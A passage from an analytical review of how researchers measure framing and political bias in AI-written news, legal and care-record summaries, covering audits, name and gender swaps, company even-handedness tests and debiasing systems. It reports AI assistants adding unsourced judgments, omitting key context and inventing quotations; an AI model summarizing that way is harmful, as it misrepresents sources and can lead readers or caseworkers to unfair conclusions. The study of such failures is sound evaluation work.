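The instruction helped slightly with interviews. On reviews, it helped the model that started out worst and made the smallest Llama much worse. It also increased position bias in all six cases, even though it mentions the middle of the text. For Llama-3-8B on reviews, position bias rose from 7.0% to 22.9%.

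Some of the other, more elaborate remedies had the model write a draft, criticize it and rewrite it. Others summarized the three parts of a text separately and joined the results, shuffled the sentences, or changed the probabilities of particular words as the model wrote. The rate of changed tone fell in 27 of the 90 combinations of 15 methods, three models and two kinds of text. Fifteen of those 27 were Phi-3-mini on reviews, where the starting rate was so high that every method helped. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's account of the work, also reports that no method was effective in all cases.

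Position bias fell in only one of the 90 combinations. Even the method that gave each third of the text an equal share of the summary raised it, from 7.0% to 15.1% for Llama-3-8B on reviews. The measure may account for part of these increases. Almost every remedy also made the summaries more similar to all parts of the source, and the gap between the first part and the middle seems to widen as similarity rises. The newer models also had high similarity and high position bias, without any remedy, so their poor scores may partly reflect summaries that follow the source more closely.

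For Llama-3-8B on reviews, the method that changed tone least often made negative words less likely, which lowered the rate of changed tone from 14.5% to 13.6%. This is a dubious way to preserve tone because it makes complaints harder for the model to report, so a customer who returned a faulty tablet might sound milder than he was. On interviews, the same method increased the rate from 21.9% to 24.9%. Making negative words less likely can only correct a summarizer that is too negative, and here the errors depended on the kind of text.

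### Flattened to the center?

Kennedy and colleagues looked at political leaning instead of tone. They gave nine models 1,000 articles, split equally among left, center and right by AllSides labels. Each model wrote four summaries of about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) per article: one faithful, one centrist, one from the left and one from the right. Gemini 3 Pro then labeled every summary without seeing the article.

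The table covers five of the models. The "faithful" column gives the share of summaries that got the same label as their source, and the other columns give the share that got the label requested in the prompt.

| Model | Faithful | Left | Centrist | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5% | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
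| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |

When asked for faithful summaries, all nine models produced summaries that received the same political label as the source only 38% to 44% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random labels. Most mismatched summaries were labeled "center", a tendency the researchers call center-collapse. On its face, this means that models asked for fidelity remove most of an article's political leaning.

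But the evaluator was poor at labeling whole articles too. In a separate test on 12,000 articles, Gemini 3 Pro's kappa against the AllSides labels was 0.205. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is 1/3, so this corresponds to an accuracy of

1/3 + 0.205 × 2/3 ≈ 0.47

If a summarizer had returned every article unchanged, the evaluator would have matched the source's label only about 47% of the time. Grok scored 44.2%, less than three points lower, a difference that chance could produce with 1,000 summaries. The lowest score, 38%, is nine points lower. Most of the apparent failure therefore comes from the evaluator and the labels, and between three and nine points come from the summarizers.

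Even this remainder may not be flattening, because a 75-word summary gives the evaluator less to go on than an article does, and the evaluator may answer "center" when it is unsure. Kennedy and colleagues could separate these explanations by having the evaluator label the same 1,000 articles and checking which labels changed. They could also cut the articles off after 75 words to measure how much of the loss comes from length alone.

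The evaluator labeled 95.3% of Grok's left-wing summaries as left, so it can recognize openly partisan writing. This shows that the models can frame a summary politically, and that their faithful summaries are much milder than their partisan ones. The high centrist scores are less impressive, because an evaluator that labels most texts "center" will usually give a centrist summary that label too. Two-thirds of the articles in this sample leaned left or right, and a centrist summary does not preserve their framing.

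Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models prefer cautious, centrist language, and that Grok's developer may have made it less cautious. This is plausible, but they didn't compare versions of a model with and without such training. Their four smaller models had less safety work, as far as outsiders can tell, yet were worse at writing from the right, scoring at most 17%. Lack of skill would explain that result better than caution would.

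### Closer to the Democrats' version

An auditor can also avoid outside labels altogether and ask which partisan summary a neutral one most resembles. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, collected 20,344 American news articles from 2019 to 2024 on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM-2) wrote a pro-Democratic, a pro-Republican and a neutral summary of each. The researchers then measured how well a classifier could tell the neutral summaries from each partisan set. Their polarization index is

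*P* = diff(Democratic, neutral) − diff(Republican, neutral)

where diff is the classifier's success. If it can tell Democratic from neutral summaries 80% of the time and Republican from neutral ones 84% of the time, *P* is −4 points. A negative value means that the neutral summaries are harder to distinguish from the Democratic ones.

The average was negative on all five topics, from −2.05 for LGBTQ+ rights to −3.63 for guns. The most extreme single value was −9.49, also for guns. One article reported hoax calls about shootings at schools in New Mexico. The neutral summary presented the calls as evidence that the country urgently needed stricter gun laws, in nearly the same words as the pro-Democratic summary. It misrepresents a report on hoax calls and would fail almost any test of neutrality.

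The averages are much smaller than that example suggests, and they have other possible explanations. Vijay and colleagues compare neutral summaries with the model's idea of each party. If the model's imitation of a Republican is a caricature, full of "border security" and "traditional values", a classifier will recognize it easily, and the neutral summaries will seem closer to the Democrats even if they have no Democratic slant. The index also doesn't account for the leaning of the articles. The researchers drew on a range of outlets for balance, but if more of the articles leaned left, faithful summaries would too.

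Kennedy and colleagues' data show how much the results depend on the way a model imitates each side. In their audit, the right-wing summaries often passed for centrist. Claude's left-wing summaries were labeled "left" 84.5% of the time, but its right-wing ones were labeled "right" only 61.3% of the time, and most of the misses were labeled "center". An index like Vijay and colleagues' would therefore place Claude's centrist summaries closer to the Republican side. That wouldn't show that Claude leans right, because both audits partly measure how strongly a model exaggerates each side when asked to. For the same reason, a negative *P* is weak evidence that the older models lean left.

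The four models' vocabulary overlapped by 55% in the pro-Democratic summaries and 52% in the pro-Republican ones. For instance, several wrote "affordable care" for Democrats and "personal responsibility" for Republicans. If models also share habits in their neutral summaries, a reader who checks one model's summary against another's may learn very little from their agreement.

### Products in use

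In laboratory audits, researchers give a model an article and ask for a summary. People more often ask an assistant a question, and it searches for news and summarizes what it finds. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied such answers in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in 14 languages, and told them to use each broadcaster's reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, opinion, editorializing and context.

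The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing (31%). These issues are mainly failures of fidelity, but editorializing is closer to framing. An answer editorializes if it adds words that imply a point of view or value judgment not found in the cited source. The journalists found significant editorializing in 141 of the 2,221 answers that drew on their organizations' content, or 6%. The rate was 11% for Gemini and just under 5% for the other three combined.

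Much of this was lexical framing. Asked how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, Perplexity described a "politically motivated formula", a judgment found in neither of the two reports it cited from the German broadcaster ZDF. ChatGPT called the methods "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Some answers also ended with an opinionated conclusion. For example, ChatGPT closed one answer about the tariffs by calling the figures behind them "exaggerated", without citing a specific source for that judgment. Readers may also attribute these additions to the broadcasters.

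Journalists found a lack of context more often than editorializing. They judged that 14% of answers lacked significant information or perspectives. The rate was 23% for Copilot, which gave the shortest answers. When Copilot summarized an article about a Czech radio debate on China's exports, it gave only one of the two debaters' views. In an answer for VRT, another Belgian broadcaster, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. The source had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. Leaving out the number studied makes the share look like 11% instead of 86%, and a judge looking for loaded words would not catch the error.

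The journalists applied a strict standard. The Dutch broadcasters objected to "positive steps in the fight against climate change", because people disagree about whether such measures are positive. The journalists may also have applied the standard unevenly. The rate of significant editorializing ranged from 2% to 15% between broadcasters, but each rated only about 120 answers, and the EBU and BBC warn against comparing countries on this basis. Nobody rated answers written by human journalists as a baseline. One advantage over the laboratory audits is that people who knew the material compared the answers with the sources.

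Assistants may have improved since. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% in the BBC's first round of research, published in February 2025, to 37% in its part of this one. Those figures cover all kinds of issues, so they don't show that editorializing declined.

In March 2025, the Los Angeles Times introduced "Insights," a feature that used AI to place opinion articles on a scale from left to right, summarize their arguments and list opposing views, without an editor's review. One of the first articles to carry it was a column by Gustavo Arellano about the Ku Klux Klan's past in Anaheim, California. Among the opposing views, the feature listed the claim that some local histories had presented the Klan of the 1920s more as a product of white Protestant culture responding to social change than as a hate movement. Critics accused the newspaper of softening the Klan's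 image, and it removed the feature from the column. Arellano said the claim was accurate, because local people had long played down the Klan in this way.

The sentence attributed the frame to others, which is usually a good way to report a frame without adopting it. But the feature had listed it as a different view on the topic, which made it look like a reasonable answer to the column. The trouble came from the rule for balance, because a product that must find an opposing view for every opinion will sometimes find one that few readers think deserves the space.

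### One summary, five verdicts

All the audits' findings can come from a single sentence. Suppose a conservative newspaper publishes an angry article opposing a new limit on rents, and a model summarizes it as "City's bold rent cap draws criticism from landlords." The table gives the likely result under each audit.

| Audit | What it compares the summary with | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pastorino and Moosavi | Journalists' summaries, on how often they are framed | Framed, because of "bold" |
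| Alessa and colleagues | The source's tone | Changed from negative to neutral |
| Kennedy and colleagues | The source's political label | Moved from right to center |
| Vijay and colleagues | The model's own partisan summaries | Closer to the Democratic version |
| EBU and BBC | The wording of the cited source | Editorialized, because the article never said "bold" |

So a summary can be more framed than a journalist's, flatter than its source and slightly to the left, without any contradiction. The first finding has no political direction. The other two concern the average position of summaries and the distance between them. Let *m* be a text's slant, with negative numbers on the left, and suppose a summarizer pulls every article *x* toward a fixed point *c*:

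*m*(summary) = *c* + *k*(*m*(*x*) − *c*)

If *k* is 1, the summarizer preserves each article's slant, and if *k* is 0, every summary has the same slant, *c*. If *k* = 0.5 and *c* = −0.4, an article at 2 produces a summary at 0.8, and an article at −2 produces one at −1.2. Both summaries are closer to the center than their articles, but the average slant has moved from 0 to −0.2. Conservative readers would notice that their newspaper's article had lost more of its slant (1.2 points against 0.8), and progressive readers would notice that theirs had lost some too.

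The audits don't provide values for *k* or *c*. Estimating them would require scoring each article and its summary for political slant with the same instrument, as Alessa and colleagues did for tone. The instrument would also have to be much more accurate than one that labels 47% of articles correctly. Random error in the articles' scores makes *k* look smaller than it is, so a summarizer that preserved slant perfectly would seem to flatten it.

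## Experiments that change one feature of the input and compare the summaries

To find out whether a name affects how a model summarizes an article, a researcher can change only the name and have the model summarize both versions. Comparing summaries of different articles doesn't isolate the name's effect. If a model writes harsher summaries of articles about Donald Trump than of articles about Joe Biden, it may only be reporting faithfully, since the articles describe different events.

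Let *m*(*a*, *x*) be some property of a summary, such as its tone, when the article names politician *a* and has other content *x*. An audit compares articles that differ in both respects:

*m*(*a*, *x*) − *m*(*b*, *y*) = [*m*(*a*, *x*) − *m*(*b*, *x*)] + [*m*(*b*, *x*) − *m*(*b*, *y*)]

The left bracket is the effect of the name, and the right bracket is the effect of the other content. An audit measures only their sum, while a swap measures the left bracket on its own. Models are convenient subjects for this, because a person who has read one version remembers it when reading the other, but a model can start afresh each time. (Researchers have also swapped the frame of prompts that ask a model for a decision instead of a summary.)

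### Trump for Biden

Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, made this swap in news articles from 2020 and 2021, of which 157,648 mentioned Trump but not Biden and 85,952 mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced every form of one name with the other, then repeated the experiment with Barack Obama and George W. Bush as the replacements. They ran both versions of each article through four summarizers from 2019 and 2020, one extractive and three abstractive.

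The abstractive summarizers tended to name Trump less often than they named another president in the same article. They also used the word "administration" less often with Trump, which Zhou and Tan interpret as treating his actions as his own rather than the government's. Most of the summarizers were more likely to write "Vice President" when the article named Biden, even in 2021, when he was president. Summaries changed most when the article was mainly about the politician, such as one on Trump's impeachment.

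The paper gives significance levels but not the size of the differences. Some of the p-values are below 10⁻²⁰, but with 157,648 pairs, a difference of about a fortieth of a standard deviation is enough to produce a p-value that small. Zhou and Tan also divided each count by the length of the summary, and abstractive summaries tended to be slightly longer when the article named Trump. A model that named every president exactly once would therefore appear to name Trump less often, which may explain part of the result.

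The summarizers' training data may explain some of the rest. The three abstractive models were fine-tuned on CNN and Daily Mail stories from 2007 to 2015. Biden was vice president for most of that time, and Trump had never held office. The summaries may therefore reflect old coverage rather than a political preference. The swap shows that the name changed the summaries but not why, and Zhou and Tan reject the interpretation that the summaries are anti-Trump.

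### Women's and men's care records

The effect of a swap is easier to judge when the swapped feature should make no difference to the summary. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested such a swap on records of older people receiving care from a London local authority. Social workers had described each person's needs in a few hundred words. Llama 3 corrected the spelling, then rewrote each text with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man".

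Rickman excluded texts that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the gender would have changed the situation. A program then compared the two versions of each remaining text and rejected pairs that differed in the number of sentences or the number of words per sentence. This left 617 pairs. Four models summarized both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

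The standard Rickman applied is counterfactual fairness:

P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a*′) = *y* | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*), for every *y*

Here *A* is the person's gender, *X* is everything else about them, and *Ŷ*(*a*′) is the system's output after someone changes the gender to *a*′. The definition requires each output to have the same probability after the change, so a model that writes partly at random can satisfy it even if its outputs differ. If *A* is the frame and *X* is the facts, the same definition defines frame-invariance for such a model.

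The table gives the main results. Regard and SiEBERT are sentiment classifiers that score each sentence from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more positive sentences.

| Model | Regard, women minus men | SiEBERT, women minus men | Physical-health terms, women | Physical-health terms, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (2019) | −0.004 | 0.009 | 6,735 | 6,734 |
| T5 (2019) | −0.005 | −0.010 | 5,568 | 5,640 |
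| Llama 3 (2024) | −0.002 | −0.006 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Gemma (2024) | 0.007 | 0.042 | 14,391 | 15,065 |

Gemma's summaries differed most between men and women, using 4.7% more physical-health terms and 8.1% more mental-health terms for men. The differences in individual words were much larger. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 and 105 times. Of 19 uses of "disabled", 18 described men. Gemma was also more likely to open a woman's summary by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs. Smith's current situation". It used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men.

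In one pair, the man had gone to hospital after a fall and been treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, a man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman with the same record was "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. Rickman found that the models had invented diagnoses in only 18 of about 1.6 million opportunities, so the differences came mainly from omissions. A care manager who read only these summaries might reasonably give the man more help.

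Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. That is encouraging because it is about the same size and age as Gemma. But Llama 3 had written both versions of every record, and may be more consistent when summarizing its own prose. Both models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and now old.

Before scoring any summaries, Rickman ran three sentiment classifiers on the paired records themselves, a precaution worth copying. One classifier gave different scores to texts that differed only in gender, so Rickman dropped it. Otherwise, its bias could have made a fair summarizer look biased. The other two classifiers agreed very little with each other (a correlation of 0.09), so the word counts are more convincing evidence.

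These comparisons are averages, which can hide differences that go in opposite directions. If a model made half of the women sound sicker than the matching men and the other half healthier, the averages for women and men could be equal while every individual's summary depended on gender. Averages also miss rare differences. BART used "unwise" 12 times about women and 5 times about men, a difference that is not statistically significant, but Rickman points out that one such remark could affect how a care worker treats someone.

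### The same judgment for different lawyers

A researcher can also keep the source fixed and vary the user's background, which tests what Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal cases and half in private disputes. For each decision, each model wrote one summary with no role, one as a judge, and one for each side, making 1,600 summaries in total.

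Two other models, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored the summaries. GPT-4o's list of relevant facts in each decision served as a checklist, and the scoring models labeled each fact as favorable, unfavorable or neutral to one side, which was the defense in criminal cases. They then checked which facts each summary contained. The fact inclusion rate is the share of the listed facts that appear in the summary. The favorability score is

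(share of favorable facts included) − (share of unfavorable facts included)

If a summary includes 6 of 10 favorable facts and 4 of 10 unfavorable ones, its score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Cho and colleagues scored the court's legal reasoning the same way. The table gives the results for criminal cases in percentage points, where positive numbers mean the summaries favored the defense. Expert-written summaries from the law blog Swissblawg served as a comparison.

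| Summary written for | Facts (GPT-4o) | Facts (DeepSeek) | Reasoning (GPT-4o) | Reasoning (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.7 | 4.8 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| Judge | 2.6 | 3.0 | −7.1 | −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | 0.1 | 1.9 | −9.3 | −10.5 |
| Defense attorney | 1.2 | 4.1 | −2.5 | −3.6 |
| Swissblawg readers | 1.2 | 4.1 | −3.7 | −6.2 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the models select content to suit the assigned role. The evidence is weak for facts, where the gap between the defense attorney's and the prosecutor's summaries is only 1.1 or 2.2 points, depending on the scoring model, and the summaries with no role favored the defense more than the defense attorney's did. The evidence is stronger for legal reasoning, where the gap is almost 7 points with either scoring model.

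Three people with Swiss legal training saw a much clearer difference in a sample of ten cases, five of them criminal. They judged all of o1's defense summaries favorable to the defense, but fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. So two summaries can contain nearly the same balance of facts and still leave readers with opposite impressions. Counting facts alone would not detect this difference, which presumably comes from the summaries' order, emphasis and wording.

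The prompts also varied the instructions along with the role. The judge's prompt specified a summary of the facts followed by the legal arguments. The defense attorney's specified arguments supporting the client, facts that substantiated them, and answers to likely counterarguments. A model that follows the defense instructions will leave out facts that don't support the client, regardless of what it has learned about defense attorneys. The summaries written for attorneys included fewer facts than those for a judge, even though o1's defense summaries were longer, averaging 670 words compared with 380 for its judge's summaries. A cleaner experiment would give every role the same instructions and change only the job title.

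Cho and colleagues also had o1 write each summary three times, and o3-mini scored each one for bias from 0 to 10. They report little variation between reruns and support this with a test that found no significant differences. But that test detects a consistent difference between, say, the first runs and the second runs, which there is no reason to expect when the order of the runs is arbitrary. Measuring rerun noise requires comparing the three summaries of each case with one another.

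### Even-handedness tests by AI companies

AI companies don't appear to publish tests of frame-invariance in summaries. The closest they come is testing how models answer political requests from different sides. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version begins, "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control."

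GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, with 1 being the most biased. It looked for answers that dismissed the user's view, amplified the user's slant, expressed the model's own political opinions, covered one side more than the other, or refused without a good reason. OpenAI wants a model's objectivity to be "invariant to prompt slant". Its models came close to this on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The example answers OpenAI had written to demonstrate objectivity also scored above zero.

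Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair made from opposing sides. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model helped equally well with both requests, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

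Anthropic's grader graded its own answers as well as its competitors', but this doesn't seem to have decided the ranking, since two competitors came out ahead. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs they both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The comparison between companies is rougher than the one between graders, because Anthropic tested some models with their usual background instructions and others, including GPT-5, without any.

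Later Claude models have scored about the same or higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October, Anthropic announced 99% for its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That website, which is run by software, could not find the number of pairs, the grader or a margin of error for the new figure. It tested Sonnet and Haiku on 36 pairs of its own, and an outside model judged between 34 and 36 of each model's pairs even-handed. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 81% to just over 99%, so a test this small can't confirm or refute Anthropic's figure.

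These tests measure symmetry more than invariance. A persuasive essay for the Democrats should differ from one for the Republicans, so a grader must judge whether two different texts are equally good. OpenAI's five questions on a topic also call for different answers, and OpenAI compares the answers' bias scores, not their content. A model could do well on both tests and still repeat an article's framing, because neither test gives it altered versions of a source text to summarize.

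### A paired-input test of frame-invariance

A researcher who wants to test frame-invariance directly can vary the source's frame and hold its facts constant. Suppose a hospital plans to close its emergency department at night. About 12 patients a night use it, the next one is 18 miles away, and the hospital will spend the $2 million it saves each year on more daytime nurses. One account opens with patients who "will be forced to travel 18 miles", and another with a hospital that "will hire more nurses". Both accounts go on to include every fact. The test then has five steps:

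1. Write a list of facts for each of many stories, and two differently framed accounts of each list.
2. Have people who haven't seen the lists write down the facts in each account, and discard any pair whose facts don't match.
3. Have the summarizer summarize each account several times, with the same instructions and settings.
4. Answer a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about every summary, without knowing which account it came from. For example, does it mention the distance, does it open with the savings, and does it call the patients "forced"?
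5. Compare the answers for summaries of different accounts, and separately for reruns on the same account.

Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, shows how to produce many such accounts. A language model rewrote 60 short news articles, each with a list of 6 to 10 facts, to favor or disfavor someone in the story, and recorded every edit. Each rewrite changed either the evaluative words, the prominence of whoever acted, or the order of information. Making each kind of change at three strengths gave 540 versions. The rules prohibited adding or removing facts, changing numbers, or suggesting new causes. Because the three kinds of change are separate, a tester could see which ones get into the summaries.

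If the summarizer writes five summaries of each account, there are 25 pairs of summaries from different accounts and 20 pairs from the same account. Suppose that, averaged over all the stories, summaries of different accounts disagree on 30% of the questions and summaries of the same account disagree on 12%. The 12% comes from variation between reruns, and the difference, 30% − 12% = 18 percentage points, is due to framing.

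Some algebra shows what this number means. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" with probability *p* for summaries of one account and *q* for summaries of the other. Two summaries of different accounts disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two reruns disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) for one account and 2*q*(1 − *q*) for the other, which averages *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting gives

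[*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)] − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)²

The result is zero only when the frame doesn't change how often the answer is "yes". Because the difference is squared, effects in opposite directions can't cancel out, as they can in a comparison of averages. But squaring also makes moderate effects look small. If 70% of the summaries of one account mention the distance and 30% of the summaries of the other do, that question contributes only 0.4² = 0.16. An overall score of 18 points could mean that the frame completely reverses the answers to 18% of the questions, or that it partly shifts the answers to a larger share.

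The margin of error depends mostly on the number of stories. If the effect of framing varies between stories with a standard deviation of 20 points, 60 stories give a standard error of 20/√60, or about 2.6 points, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 23 points. Rerunning the same few stories more times wouldn't show whether the result holds for others.

A summarizer can score zero by writing the same uninformative sentence every time, so the tester should also report how many of the listed facts each summary keeps. The table shows four hypothetical summarizers.

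| Summarizer | Disagreement across frames | Disagreement between reruns | Due to framing | Facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 12% | 18 points | 70% |
| B | 14% | 10% | 4 points | 68% |
| C | 7% | 5% | 2 points | 25% |
| Always returns "An event took place" | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0% |

B is the best choice for most purposes, although it ranks third on invariance. It removes most of A's framing effect and loses two points of fact recall, whereas C gains two more points of invariance by leaving out most of the story. Judges should score recall separately for each account and for the facts that help each side, as Cho and colleagues did, because a summarizer that always dropped the 18-mile journey would be invariant and still favor the hospital.

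A fact swap can also check recall. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) replaces one fact in the source, for example changing "nearly three quarters of primary schools" to "nearly two thirds", and measures how much this changes the probability a language model gives to an existing summary. The probability should change more if the summary states the fact than if it omits it. A tester can also have the summarizer summarize the altered source, to distinguish a summarizer that ignores framing from one that ignores its input. If the altered source puts the emergency department 40 miles away instead of 18, a summary that mentions the distance should change.

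### Where swaps go wrong

Swapped texts can be unnatural. If Biden's name replaces Trump's in an article about Trump's impeachment, the article describes something that never happened, and a model may respond to that as well as to the name. Zhou and Tan found the largest changes in articles mainly about the politician, where a swap is also least believable. *COVERAGE-TRACE* requires an altered text to be grammatical and plausible in context, and the same rule would help here.

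Even a natural rewording may change a summary for reasons unrelated to framing. A model whose reruns always agree might still change its summary when "begin" is replaced with "start". A tester can measure this effect by adding a third account that rewords one of the framed accounts without changing its frame. If summaries of the two accounts with the same frame disagree on 20% of the questions, then 8 of the 18 points come from rewording in general, and only 10 from the frame.

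A swap can also change the facts unintentionally. "The hospital will close the department" and "the department will close" describe the same event, but only the first identifies who made the decision. If that matters to readers, the two accounts aren't equivalent. Rickman's exclusions dealt with the obvious cases, but they also removed records in which gender was relevant, so the results don't show how the models handle those records. The problem is worse for informational framing, because the test can vary the order and prominence of the facts but not which facts the writer chose.

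A model that passes a test for one feature may still fail for another. Rickman changed gender but not ethnicity, so Llama 3's good result doesn't show whether it treats ethnic groups alike. The result may not even hold for gender in other material, since Rickman notes that other researchers found more gender bias when Llama 3 summarized Wikipedia content. The Home Office would have to run its own swaps on asylum interviews, one for each feature it wants its summaries to ignore.

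## Systems built to remove framing, or to keep it

Since at least 2022, researchers have tried to train news summarizers not to pass on their sources' framing. Others have worked toward the opposite goal, a summary that keeps the author's moral language or political stance.

### NeuS and the AllSides editors

To train and test their system, NeuS, Lee and colleagues collected 3,564 triplets from the AllSides roundups. Each triplet has a left, a center and a right article on one event, and comes with the headline and short summary that AllSides' editors wrote. The team fine-tuned BART, a 2019 language model with 406 million parameters, on about two-thirds of the triplets and tested it on the rest.

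Lee and colleagues trained their baseline to produce the editors' summary from the three articles. They also gave NeuS the three headlines, and trained it to write the editors' headline before their summary. BART generates each word based on the ones before it, so a neutral headline should lead to a neutral summary. They chose this order because they had noticed that a headline usually condenses the framing of its article.

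To score the results, they used a lexicon in which people had rated English words from 0 to 1 for valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how intense it is). The score takes four steps:

1. Delete every word of the machine summary that also appears in the editors' summary.
2. Of the remaining words, keep those with a valence above 0.65 or below 0.35.
3. Add up their arousal ratings.
4. Average the totals over all the test summaries.

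A lower score is supposed to mean less framing. Lee and colleagues also measured factual consistency with FeQA, a program that checks whether the same questions have the same answers in a summary and its source.

| Text | Arousal | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Source articles | 10.40 | – |
| LexRank, which copies sentences | 4.76 | 53.44% |
| BART trained to summarize single articles | 3.32 | 58.03% |
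| BART trained to summarize sets of articles | 8.61 | 21.06% |
| BART trained on AllSides (the baseline) | 2.85 | 58.50% |
| NeuS | 2.53 | 45.95% |

NeuS scored 0.32 lower than the baseline on arousal and 12.55 points lower on factual consistency, as measured by FeQA. LexRank only copies sentences, so it can't invent anything, yet it scored just 53.44%. FeQA therefore clearly misses a lot of agreement between summaries and their sources. NeuS also paraphrased more than the baseline, which copied many sentences whole, and FeQA may have more trouble recognizing paraphrases, but some of NeuS's errors were real.

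In one test case, House Democrats had requested documents from 81 people and organizations for an investigation of President Trump. The right-leaning article said that Democrats were "desperate to take down President Donald Trump" and that the earlier Russia probe had wasted time and taxpayers' money. LexRank copied both claims, and the baseline's whole summary was the sentence about waste. NeuS generated a summary in which the House Select Committee on Intelligence had requested documents from 81 people and entities close to Trump, including his sons and Jared Kushner.

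NeuS's version is much calmer, but it makes two mistakes that don't raise its arousal score. It names the Intelligence Committee, which none of the three source passages mentions; the left-leaning article said that the requests came from the Judiciary Committee. It also leaves out what the Democrats were investigating, which the editors had summarized as Trump's business dealings, his interactions with Russia and possible obstruction of justice.

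Models can also invent framing. A BART model trained on sets of articles made up further quotations from Trump when it summarized a report that he had called a BuzzFeed story "phony", including one about the "fake news media" working overtime. This is probably one reason the model's arousal score is so close to that of the sources.

### What the arousal score counts

Because the score is a sum, it depends on length. Deleting three-quarters of the words in the source articles at random would lower the expected score from 10.40 to about 2.6, nearly as low as NeuS's, though the remaining words would be just as loaded. Dividing by the number of words would correct this.

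The first step causes a different problem, because it treats the editors' summary as neutral. The AllSides summary about Ukraine contained the phrase "dig up dirt", so a model could repeat the phrase without penalty. *AdvSumm* (Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a later system, gives an example about DACA, a program that protects some young immigrants from deportation. The machine summary and the editors' summary both called DACA "a controversial program", and the machine summary's positive arousal score was zero. Gupta and colleagues consider that score clearly wrong.

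The second step discards some loaded words. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists "controversial" with a valence of 0.27 and an arousal of 0.89, and "blow" with 0.32 and 0.75. A summary that calls a ruling on a "controversial" law a "blow" therefore gets 1.64 points, the sum of the two arousal ratings, if the editors used neither word. But "stalled", Lee and colleagues' own example of lexical framing, has a valence of 0.37, just inside the range that the score excludes.

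Intense language is also a weak sign of political slant. Liu, Luo and colleagues scored the articles in the AllSides data and found averages of 7.52 for the left, 7.29 for the center and 7.42 for the right. Only the difference between left and center was statistically significant. A summarizer could therefore reproduce one side's choice of facts in flat language and score well.

The score agrees to some extent with people's judgments of bias. Lee and colleagues showed people from outside the United States 50 pairs of summaries and asked which summary in each pair was more biased. The majority chose the summary with the higher arousal score 80% of the time. But if the more biased summaries also tended to be longer, part of this agreement may be due to length.

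### Later training methods

Bang, Lee and Fung (2023), in *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss*, added a second task to BART's training. Besides learning to write the editors' summary, the model had to produce the right-leaning article from the left-leaning one, and the reverse. They combined the two tasks in one quantity for the training to minimize:

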